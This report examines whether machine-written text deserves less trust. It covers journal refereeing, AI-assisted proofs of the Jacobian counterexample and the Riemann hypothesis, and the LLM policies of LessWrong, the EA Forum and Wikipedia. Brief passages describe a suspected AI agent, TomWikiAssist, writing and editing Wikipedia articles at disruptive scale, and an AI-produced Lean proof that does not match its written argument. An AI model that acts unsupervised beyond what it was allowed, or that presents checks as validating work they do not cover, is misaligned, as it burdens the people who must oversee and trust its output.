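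Going by the table, Grumpy Logician seems right as long as refereeing is fairly good but not superb. In that case, a reader of the journal should still trust the expert's paper quite a bit more. But Miller makes a good point about unknown authors. The 30% figure applies to experts, and a stranger's name doesn't show that the stranger is one.

Even where authorship adds information, a journal can pass it on to readers with a label. Suppose the journal in the example published equal numbers of expert and machine papers without saying which were which. The chance that a given article was sound would fall from 84% to about 70%, and the journal's name would be worth less to everyone. If it labelled the machine papers, readers could trust the expert papers as much as before and decide for themselves whether to read the others. Schwitzgebel's argument therefore supports disclosure at least as well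 as a ban.

### Sniff tests and handshakes

Eli Alshanetsky agreed completely with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but not that journals should require papers to be written by humans. There is no public way to verify that a human wrote a paper, so he argued that the requirement becomes a mixture of honour pledges and "subjective sniff tests". To get published, authors would need either a reputation that makes editors believe them or a style that a particular group of philosophers reads as human. In both cases peer review would lose what remains of its anonymity. Rules against plagiarism work better because an editor can compare the copy with the original.

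Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about publishing in general. It predicts that outlets that want only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they already trust. That would hurt graduate students with no reputation, who benefit most from anonymous review.

The sniff test is close to what referees now do. Daily Nous's *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises them to collect suspicious passages, briefly explain what is wrong with each and write to the editor. It tells them not to use a detector, partly because uploading the manuscript may breach confidentiality and partly because it considers detectors' accuracy questionable.

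People aren't very good at telling AI writing from human writing just by reading it. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, shared a test that asks people to tell human hotel reviews from AI ones. His colleagues got between 53% and 66% right. Sam Duncan scored 75% while half watching a cartoon with his children, and objected that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so a philosophy paper should be easier to judge. He is probably right, but a referee who wrongly accused one author in four would still do a lot of damage.

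Software does much better, and in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) considers the best detectors fairly reliable. This weakens Alshanetsky's objection but doesn't remove it, because a wrongly flagged author has no obvious way to prove the mistake.

Better detection may also deprive authors of their anonymity, as Alshanetsky feared, though by a different route. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, points to another result from Desai and colleagues. Given only a text, with no candidates or writing samples, the best model identified who wrote 56% of private peer reviews. People with a lot of writing online are easier to identify, so established philosophers would presumably be among the easiest. An editor who asks a model whether a human wrote a submission could find out who wrote it by asking almost the same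 question.

Jessie Ewesmont defended the requirement on more modest grounds, arguing that editors can reject the clear cases and give authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear ones, and that announcing the rule will discourage some people from submitting machine-written papers. That seems reasonable, since few rules catch everyone. But obviously machine-written papers are often bad, and a journal would reject those anyway. The rule's value therefore depends on keeping out good machine-written papers, which an editor judging by impression is most likely to miss.

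### The Jacobian conjecture

Patrick Lin, also commenting on Schwitzgebel's argument, thought comparisons between philosophy and mathematics were misleading because philosophers usually have no clear way to verify an answer. An AI result from the same month shows how different the situation is when an answer can be clearly verified.

On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture in algebra, was false. He did not try to sound authoritative. Monash Lens took the title of its article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, from his post.

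The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into several others using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three variables.

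Anyone can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and then finding two different inputs that give the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one output back to both inputs. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a short piece of code. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called it extremely quick to verify and thought a brute-force search very unlikely to have found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

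People may have looked at the formula sooner because Alpöge posted it, but it would have been just as correct if a stranger had.

### The Riemann hypothesis

About a week before that announcement, Braham had asked Schwitzgebel's supporters whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. Kris Rhodes later answered that it would be, but that this was the wrong question. Readers have to decide what to do when a computer *claims* to have solved it, and for the AI of the day Rhodes's answer was "still a hard no". Rhodes added that people could check a real proof formally, so the choice of words needn't matter, "unlike philosophy".

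The hypothetical came true four months later, on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results.

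Mathematicians then had to answer Rhodes's question about a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that such claims appear every year and are almost all wrong. This one was different because Alpöge was a serious number theorist and a computer could check the code. His reputation was the kind of evidence about evidence that Schwitzgebel describes, and it probably helped persuade people to run the check.

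By the next day they needed his reputation much less. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof with "full confidence" after four checks:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
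3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several independently written checkers accepted it as well.

The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect, so the result would stand even if the proof had come from someone they distrusted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. But the statement is short, and an expert can read it without reading the 17 million lines.

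Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the same day Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Later that day, Vakil had to add a note to his post because readers using AI models had written to him about problems in the argument. Anyone who trusted the draft more because a human wrote it would have backed the wrong proof.

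However, a proof that can be checked may not have been checked yet. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had set out the four checks eight days before the Riemann announcement, noted that nobody had yet run the key tests on many of these results. Until somebody does, a mathematician choosing which to read is in much the same position as a philosopher choosing among drafts.

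Philosophy is partly checkable. Braham replied to Lin that philosophers can check whether Kant's formulations of his moral law are equivalent, or whether a position turns out to be the same as the one it was meant to avoid. They do this by arguing in ordinary language, which misses more errors than Lean does, but some arguments are much easier to test than others. Who wrote a paper should matter less for a short impossibility proof than for an interpretation of Hegel.

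### What is left once a proof is checked

Verifying a proof doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. OpenAI announced on 8 September that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, report that the announcement started a debate about what the humans and the machines had each contributed. Alpöge has been fairly specific about credit. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he described guiding the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

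That took months of expert work, unlike a theorem that came from one prompt. Both theorems may be true, but a hiring committee would want to know which one took the work, and it can't tell from the code. Here, how a theorem was produced matters for its own sake, not as a sign of its quality.

The proof also has to be explained. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are and puts this one last. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

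Even the tiny Jacobian counterexample is only partly understood. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen can explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

Kenny Easwaran passed on an account from someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about. Only about ten were worth reading, partly because some of the correct ones were so badly written.

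In early September, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already get by without an answer, so much of the problem's value lies in the methods people might invent while solving it. If nobody can learn from the AI's solution, mathematicians lose a good reason to invent those methods.

These are serious complaints, but they are mostly about quality. A human could also publish a correct proof that nobody understands, and it would have the same faults. Under the content view, a reader can count a lack of explanation against a text without asking where it came from.

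A proof now reveals less about the person behind it. In the past, someone who proved a hard theorem almost always understood why it was true. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value when a machine can produce proofs without that understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, much as mathematicians have long done for new proofs.

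Explanations are harder to check than proofs, though, because they are written for people. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. The computer's approval of the code therefore isn't evidence that the written argument is right. Someone who wants to understand the result has to read the prose and judge it with limited time and expertise, and knowing who wrote it helps.

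## LessWrong's rule that machine-written text must be marked

LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where readers vote posts up or down. Few posts include a proof that software can check, so readers often have to trust the writer's claims. Since March 2026, the forum has required writers to mark any passage whose words came from an LLM. The forum's main reason for this rule would apply even if the passage were accurate and well written.

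### Two sets of rules

The forum's first rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could include it if they added significant value, met a high standard and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the usual style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words.

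The moderators were also protecting their own time. In the comments on that policy, one of them said that the forum received four or five LLM-written posts a day, which were evidently much worse than the others. Raemon, another moderator, added that moderators need posts to be *reliably* true, not just true in a particular case, so that they don't have to spend long on each one. A reader objected that they would want an AI-generated post if it passed every quality check. Someone replied that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either. Besides, readers can get LLM text for themselves, using prompts that suit them, while human writing is comparatively scarce.

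The rule about style had a larger effect than the moderators intended. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which announced the current rules, admits that it amounted to a ban on LLM use. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. The new policy replaces it with a definition of "LLM output":

| Writers must mark | Writers need not mark |
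|---|---|
| Text that an LLM wrote | Text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited | Text that a person wrote, using facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help |
| Text that an LLM wrote and a person edited | Computer code |

LessWrong's rule covers more than this report means by "machine-written", because an LLM's draft still counts after a person has reworded most of it. Writers must put LLM output in a block that names the model and uses a different typeface. Software scores the rest of the post for LLM writing and rejects the post if the score is too high. This check now applies to established users, who used to be exempt, and the moderators have lowered the score at which a post is rejected. New users who submit mostly LLM blocks will probably have their posts refused, but established users may try it and see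 how readers react.

The moderators deliberately made the blocks that mark LLM text faint. Several readers couldn't tell where the LLM's passage in the announcement ended, and one nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule. A moderator replied that anyone curious could find out within five seconds, and that a more obtrusive design would tempt writers to leave LLM text unmarked. He wanted to convey that a good post can contain plenty of LLM text. Readers may not take the blocks that way, since one said they would show him whom to ignore.

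### TsviBT's argument

The announcement takes much of its reasoning from TsviBT, a LessWrong user who published *LLM-generated text is not testimony* there in November 2025. The argument has four steps:

1. When people read each other's words, they care about the thinking that produced them, perhaps more than about the words.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't do for readers what a person's text does.
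4. So nobody should share LLM text as if a person had written it, and it is unwise to read it that way.

The first step rests on an account of what people do when they assert something. Someone who tells a forum that a drug is safe implies that they believe it for good reasons, that it matters to the discussion, and that they will answer questions about it. Readers roughly remember who has been right about what, and they trace claims back to their origin. In TsviBT's example, David concludes that a group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has one witness instead of two. LLM text makes this mistake easier. If two users have the same model write up the same claim, they look like independent sources, and neither post shows where the claim came from.

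TsviBT supports the second step by pointing out that nobody continues to think about an LLM's text after it appears, so readers can't watch the idea develop, question the thinker or hold the thinker to the group's standards. A commenter objected that GPT-5 already corrected itself and looked things up when given a hard enough task, and failed only to learn from the exchange. In reply to similar objections, TsviBT accepted that LLMs probably have the mental states needed for grammar or for knowing the capital of Iraq, but argued that they lack the deeper processes that create concepts, which novel science needs. That view was easier to maintain in 2025 than it is now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although a proof doesn't settle whether a model forms concepts as people do.

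The essay opens with an objection to the whole argument. If two people think in different ways but publish identical texts, the texts must have the same effect on the reader, who sees nothing else, so the writers' thinking can't matter. In the essay's terms, text "screens off" thought, meaning that once you have the text, knowing about the thinking adds nothing.

TsviBT answers that the process behind a text determines how readers should interpret it and how they should deal with the person who published it. For example, if both bus-fare articles say that the night buses lose money, a resident who doubts it can ask the reporter which accounts she used and whether she counted the government subsidy. If the reporter turns out to be wrong, the resident will trust her less next time. The resident has nobody to ask about the LLM's article unless somebody has adopted it as their own. The objection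 is correct about a reader who doesn't know where the text came from and does nothing more with it, but not about one who wants to follow up.

TsviBT also notes that real texts are not identical, because a writer's choice of words shows how they think. Schwitzgebel makes much the same point about experts.

The essay is less convincing when it argues that nobody ever has a good reason to post LLM text. According to the essay, people shouldn't post text containing something surprising that they haven't investigated, those who have investigated it could write something better themselves, and text with nothing surprising in it isn't worth posting. But many people who have investigated a subject couldn't write something better. As one commenter replied, making a text readable is a separate skill, and not everyone has it. A non-native speaker with a good score on an English test had complained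 about the 2025 policy because it was so hard to write clearly in English without sounding like an AI. The essay also asks posters to share the prompt instead of the output, but useful text often comes out of a long conversation that no single prompt would reproduce.

### Being told something

In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*. For example, if Anne says that she knows where the keys are, she intends her listener to believe that she knows.

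That intention isn't enough. In one of Grice's examples, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead, and she can see that he wants her to, but he hasn't *told* her anything. The head would convince her whatever he intended. On Grice's account, a speaker who means that John is dead intends three things:

1. The listener will believe that John is dead.
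2. The listener will recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. Recognising it will be part of the listener's reason for believing it.

The third condition is puzzling, because somebody wanting me to believe something doesn't seem like much of a reason to believe it. A neighbour's wet umbrella in the hall is evidence of rain, but not if I learn that she wetted it under a tap to make me think it was raining. Yet when she tells me that it is raining, she also wants me to believe it, and I usually do.

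Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that telling gives a listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. When a neighbour freely assures me that it is raining, I believe *her*, which is different from believing the statement. In Nickel's example of this kind of view, Frost says that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library, and a person who believes him doesn't treat his claim as one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest.

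Other philosophers think that testimony is evidence like any other. They would say that an LLM with a good record gives readers the same kind of reason to accept a claim as a person with an equally good record does. Moran would presumably compare an LLM that was right 99 times in 100 to an excellent thermometer. People could sensibly rely on it, but they wouldn't be believing anyone. LessWrong's moderators don't have to settle this dispute, because their rule makes sense as long as readers want somebody's assurance as well as good evidence, and many clearly do.

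*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) applies the same distinction to LLMs. A model trained on a vast amount of testimony can reproduce its forms, but it lacks the standing of someone who testifies, because no speaker takes responsibility for the output. The paper discusses Ruyant's rival view that a chatbot's words are props in a game of make-believe. Even Ruyant grants that the words become news, emails or scientific prose when people adopt them as their own. If so, a person can supply the missing assurance afterwards.

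### Whose testimony it isn't

People who say that LLM text isn't testimony may mean that machines have no mind behind their words. They may instead mean that the words aren't the poster's own, whether or not machines have minds. Or they may be thinking that someone who posts a text vouches that it is worth reading.

If LLMs turn out to have beliefs, the claim about missing minds would be weaker, though it might still be partly right, because a model could have beliefs that its sentences don't express. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traces why LLMs usually deny being conscious. The standard denial was almost absent from the huge body of text that the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later in training. The denial is therefore better evidence about those dialogues than about the model. Šekrst uses two conditions from the philosophy of testimony,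 reference and causation, to decide when a model's report about itself can count as evidence. Roughly, if an LLM writes that a result surprised it, the report can count only if the words refer to some state of the model and that state caused them.

The claim about the poster's own words doesn't depend on any of this. A prominent reply to TsviBT says that LLM text is "not your testimony", whether or not it is testimony. If a colleague wrote my post, her mind would be behind it, but readers would still get a false picture of mine. The 2026 announcement relies on this version of the claim, saying that readers needn't accept that LLMs lack mental elements because it is enough that somebody else produced the text. The danger is that a poster publishes a claim that sounds more confident than they are, and notices only when a reader asks about it and they reread the sentence.

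The claim about vouching also holds, for a similar reason. Another LessWrong moderator made it, and is less bothered by false statements beginning with "I" than by a broken promise. In the moderator's view, someone who posts a text implies that each statement in it is interesting and contributes to a wider conversation. A poster who hasn't read the LLM's text properly can't honestly imply that, however clever the LLM is.

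These two surviving claims support different rules. If the problem is that the words belong to someone else, marking them solves it, as quotation marks do. Careless vouching can be prevented without a mark, by reading the text closely before posting it. People vouch for other people's writing whenever they recommend an article. Neither claim justifies refusing a marked passage from someone who has read it and thinks it is good. Only the claim about missing minds comes close to justifying that, and it is also the one that better models are most likely to undermine.

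One of LessWrong's own rules fits badly with the claim that machine-written text has no mind behind it. AI agents, meaning LLMs that act with some independence, normally need a human partner to vouch for their posts. But since 2025 the policy has let an agent post alone if it has little-known information and has thought carefully about whether publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future. This applies even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. It would be strange to invite AI agents to blow the whistle if there could never be a mind behind what they write.

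### Facts, endorsement and prejudice

One commenter on TsviBT's essay cared far more about whether a text matches the world than about what sort of mind produced it, though they would still want to know that an LLM was involved. TsviBT had already argued in the essay that readers can't easily verify most of what others tell them, including expert opinions, obscure observations and personal stories, so they rely on someone's word even for facts about the world.

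Another commenter argued that whether it matters if an LLM wrote something depends on the text. One hypothetical post contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. If anyone can easily check the number, it is just as valuable when an LLM generated it, as with the Jacobian counterexample. A second hypothetical post collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses from interviews in nursing homes. Those interviews are worthless if an LLM generated them, even if no reader could tell.

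The commenter compared a real post to the interviews. Its author, Buck, had used Claude to generate the text and then edited it substantially, and the moderators had selected it for special attention. The post included a remark about spending a lot of unsupervised time online as a teenager and finding this basically great. Claude had no such experience to report, but Buck later published his original draft, which contained the remark word for word. Without that draft, readers could not have known that the remark was his own testimony. Putting the text in a block marked as machine-written would have been accurate for many of its sentences but misleading for that one.

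The most persistent objection to the 2026 rules came from Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his writing, and edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label four of his popular posts as LLM output, and he expected readers to take the label as permission to ignore the posts. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested tagging posts on a scale of how much an LLM had contributed.

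A moderator replied that such a tag wouldn't serve the rule's purpose of keeping posts as testimony. Writers on LessWrong often say that something surprised them or felt wrong. If an LLM made up half of those reactions, readers can't tell which half from a "50% AI" label. Nanda then offered to state instead that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself. The moderator accepted this as roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because new users made the same declaration every day above worthless posts, and many respected users also got it wrong, though less often.

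The moderators eventually let Nanda carry on. They hadn't had dictation in mind when they wrote the rules, they counted his kind of editing as light, and their detector gave all four posts a score of zero. One of them said the result was fine if Nanda could answer questions about his confidence without discovering that he disagreed with his own post. That condition tests whether he endorses what he published. Moderators use the rule about wording as a proxy for this because they can't see whether a writer endorses each sentence. Nanda's complaint that the published rule appeared to forbid what he was doing seems fair.

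The moderators also have some reason for their distrust. Another user in the discussion had dictated two-thirds of a long series of posts to Claude without noticing any loss of quality. On rereading the cleaned-up transcripts later, the user found them basically useless and began rewriting everything by hand, mostly blaming the dictation for being too vague. This is a single case, but it shows that a careful person can stand by a text and later change their mind.

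One user objected that someone who got an LLM to do useful AI safety research would also have to persuade people to read it despite the label, when good research should be enough. A moderator told the user to look through the forum's rejected posts and asked whether unmarked LLM text would really improve what people read. He also thought that the LLMs of early 2026 needed so much expert checking to do such research that the expert might as well write it up. If that changed, he said, the forum would have to rethink a great deal. His answer is reasonable for a forum overrun with bad submissions, but it makes the rule depend on how good the models are, which the argument from testimony was supposed to avoid.

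On the EA Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, *midtermist12's quick takes* argues that readers may skip a post because it sounds like AI, since most such posts are bad. But once they have read the post and found its faults, it is "pure prejudice" to treat those faults as worse because an LLM produced them.

A critic replied with two comparisons. An essay in Comic Sans, a font that serious writers avoid, may put readers off, but once they have read the essay, they learn nothing more from the font. With a psychology paper by a researcher known for faking data, readers should trust it less than the same paper by someone else, even after reading it with normal care. The critic thought it was far from obvious whether an LLM's text is more like the essay or the paper.

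As with the genetic fallacy, whether it matters that an LLM wrote a post depends on what the reader can check. The LLM matters no more than the font when the whole argument is on the page, but it is more like the suspect paper when the post reports statistics that the reader won't look up. midtermist12 is right about faults that the reader has fully understood, such as a missing step in an argument, which is equally serious whoever left it out.

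### Writing as proof of effort

Someone in the discussion of the 2026 rules called writing a "proof-of-work" that LLM use greatly weakens or even destroys. On this view, a long, well-organised post used to show that its author had spent hours on the subject, because such a post was hard to fake. Now an LLM may have produced it from a ten-word prompt.

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern treats this as a matter of fairness. A comment is a gift from its author, but readers also give their time, believing that the author tried to make it worth reading. Gwern therefore argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Under the proposal, people may post an LLM's answer if they label it as a sample or improve it first, for instance by checking that its references exist.

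LessWrong's old guideline asked authors to spend at least a minute per 50 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes 12 seconds to read 50 words, so the author had to spend at least five times as long as any one reader. That is still much less time than all the readers spend together. If 100 people read a 1,500-word post, they spend ten hours in total, while the guideline asks the author for half an hour.

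Effort is only a proxy for quality, though. Someone who knows a subject well can write a useful post in 20 minutes, and someone else can work for a week on a bad one. Effort is also hard to observe. One LessWrong user suggested having the editor record how long people spend on a draft, but anyone could inflate that time by leaving the draft open.

Requiring effort also keeps out people who have little time. midtermist12, who has a full-time job, said the alternative to using AI was not to post at all. The same could apply to a parent with half an hour to spare, or to an expert who struggles to organise an argument. After several exchanges, midtermist12 conceded that the effort of writing had been a safeguard, since authors who wasted readers' time also wasted their own. A forum that removes this effort therefore needs another way to discourage bad posts. Authors could spend their time checking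 the text instead of wording it, which would help all of these people and still take some effort. But readers can't see checking, whereas they used to be able to see at least some of the work that went into prose.

### The EA Forum's labels

The original version of *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), published on 7 May, required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. The moderators described this as a middle way between a ban, which would lose writers who find LLMs helpful, and leaving everything to readers' votes, which would waste time on posts that look good but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

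Some users disliked where the warning appeared. One wanted the first line of an essay to interest the reader. Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought that authors might avoid using an LLM to escape the warning, even if their posts got worse. Tremlett replied that the warning was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly less appealing, and that he expected few posts to get worse.

The larger problem was that readers learned little from disclosures. Authors who had used no AI, or only for research, added needless notices. Others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. Nanda had offered LessWrong the same declaration, and it had become a standard phrase. On 3 July the moderators stopped requiring disclosure. Pangram's detector now scans each post, and the site labels it "Partly", "Mostly" or "~Entirely" AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled.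 Because no detector is perfect, the labels use broad bands that leave some light AI use unlabelled, and authors can dispute them.

LessWrong asks authors to mark particular passages as LLM-written and rejects posts that seem to hide LLM text, so its readers can see which sentences an author claims as their own. The EA Forum publishes such posts with a label that covers the whole post. Its labels are harder to evade with a false statement, but a reader of a "partly AI-written" post can't tell whether the LLM wrote the personal story or the summary of someone else's study. Neither system relies on authors' honesty alone. On the EA Forum, people's word about who wrote their posts was so unreliable that software had to replace it, which is a slight problem for the idea of testimony.

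Before the change, two users had argued about what such a label is for. Brad West couldn't see why it mattered so much who drafted the words. He argued that someone who restated an LLM's mistaken research in their own words would have nothing to disclose, while someone who checked every claim and worked with an LLM to make the wording clear would have to post a warning. West thought the rule missed many bad uses of AI and caught many good ones.

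Nick Laing agreed that this was a reasonable view, but for him the quality of the ideas is only half of what matters on the forum. The other half is contact with the person who had them. When he sees West's name on a post, he wants to hear West's voice, as if they were talking in a public place. He compared LLM text to a post in which a research assistant wrote half the words. He said that votes can sort good arguments from bad, but readers can't tell whose words they are reading, so somebody has to tell them.

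Laing also found AI writing dull and samey, but he treated that as a secondary problem. His main reason was the value of human contact, which applies even when two texts are identical. A letter from a friend and a copy by a stranger contain the same news, but most people would rather hear from the friend. He was willing to lose some decent posts for the sake of human voices. He expected to change his mind once good LLM writing became indistinguishable from human writing, because nobody could then enforce the rule, not because he would value the contact any less.

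Wanting contact with a person is a good reason to want a label, but a poor reason to remove a post that other people are happy to read, since those who want a person's own words can skip it. Contact matters more in comments, which people reply to partly to talk to whoever wrote them, than in a cost estimate for malaria nets, where many readers just want the figure. The EA Forum labels posts automatically but only asks for disclosure in comments, so its automatic labels are missing where contact probably matters most.

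Vasco Grilo wanted a third thing, someone to hold accountable for a post, however much of it an LLM had written. He wondered whether the forum should ban anonymous users after giving them a chance to identify themselves. He would accept a named person vouching for a post they hadn't written, so the usual objections to AI apply less to disclosed ghostwriting than to posts by anonymous humans.

West wants to know whether anyone checked the ideas, which the labels do little to show. LessWrong's moderators, for example, had picked out a post about solar storms that a user later cited as a warning about research done with an LLM's help. Another user had shown the post to an expert, who reportedly found its plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it contained more errors than he would have liked, though he tentatively thought its main claim was still sound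 and that most complaints about the LLM were misplaced. Neither forum would require a label today if an author wrote up research like that in their own words.

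## Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles

Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has prohibited editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles, even if they disclose it. This rule is stricter than LessWrong's, although LessWrong's main reason for marking machine-written text mostly doesn't apply to an encyclopedia. A Wikipedia article isn't meant to be anybody's testimony. Many people may work on it, often under pseudonyms, and none of them can ask readers to take their word for a claim. Under the site's verifiability policy, a reader who follows a claim's citation should find the claim in the source.

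### From speedy deletion to a ban

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. In August 2025, editors let administrators skip the discussion if an article showed obvious signs that a machine had generated it and nobody had reviewed it. One such sign is a leftover sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning behind the change, which was that people could now generate bogus articles quickly and the site needed an equally quick way to delete them.

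On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It didn't bar anyone from adding machine-written paragraphs to existing articles. A proposal for a more substantial guideline failed, although participants in the discussion agreed that editors needed better guidance of roughly that kind.

Opinion then shifted. Administrators received more and more reports about LLMs, and in early March 2026 a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. The editor Ellia Lebleu points out that an agent can work 24 hours a day and disrupt the site on a much larger scale than even a person using an LLM (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair machine-written text,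 and proposed the current guideline. Editors accepted it on 20 March by 40 votes to 2 (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) is only a few paragraphs long. It bans the practice, with two exceptions, on the grounds that LLM text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". Editors may ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules that require them to know both languages well enough to check the result.

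The first exception comes with a warning that LLMs may do more than an editor asks. Suppose an editor cites a book for the claim that some historians doubt the date of a battle, and the LLM shortens this to "historians doubt the date". The book does not support the new sentence.

The guideline also warns against judging by style, because some people write like LLMs. Editors need more evidence than that before they punish anyone, and should look at whether the text meets the content policies and at the person's other recent edits. This caution is sensible, given how often even experienced readers could be wrong. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of LLMs could correctly tell about 90% of the time whether an article was machine-generated. Suppose they recognise human-written and machine-written articles equally well, and that 100 of every 1,000 articles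 are machine-written. They will correctly identify 90 of those, but will also mistake 90 of the 900 human-written articles for machine-written ones, so half of their accusations will be wrong.

Wikipedia can suspend or permanently ban people for disruptive editing if they repeatedly misuse LLMs, though they can appeal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026).

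German Wikipedia had already adopted a ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour. It appears to be broader than the English ban, since heise online lists exceptions for translation, finding errors and research, but not for improving an editor's prose. In May, Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a ban much like the English one. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), the person who adds a text also has final responsibility for it. So the Ukrainian editors didn't think that having a person responsible for every edit was enough to let machine-written articles in.

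### Authorship as a proxy

English Wikipedia's ban depends on how someone produced the text, but the stated reason for it is quality. Editors exclude machine-written text because it so often contains unsupported claims. A reason like this can justify a rule even if some of the articles it excludes don't have this problem.

Wikipedia's history suggests that most editors don't object to machines as such. In 2002 a program called rambot turned US census data into short articles, and it started the great majority of the site's articles on American towns, cities and counties. Its prose was dull, but anyone could see where the numbers came from. Wikipedia still allows bots if people approve and supervise them.

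The exception for translation makes sense on the same reading, because the guideline is more permissive where machine text is easier to check. A bilingual editor can compare a translation with the original line by line, which is much easier than tracing the sources of a paragraph that an LLM wrote from scratch. A rule meant to keep out machine wording would surely cover translations too, since an LLM chooses almost every word of them.

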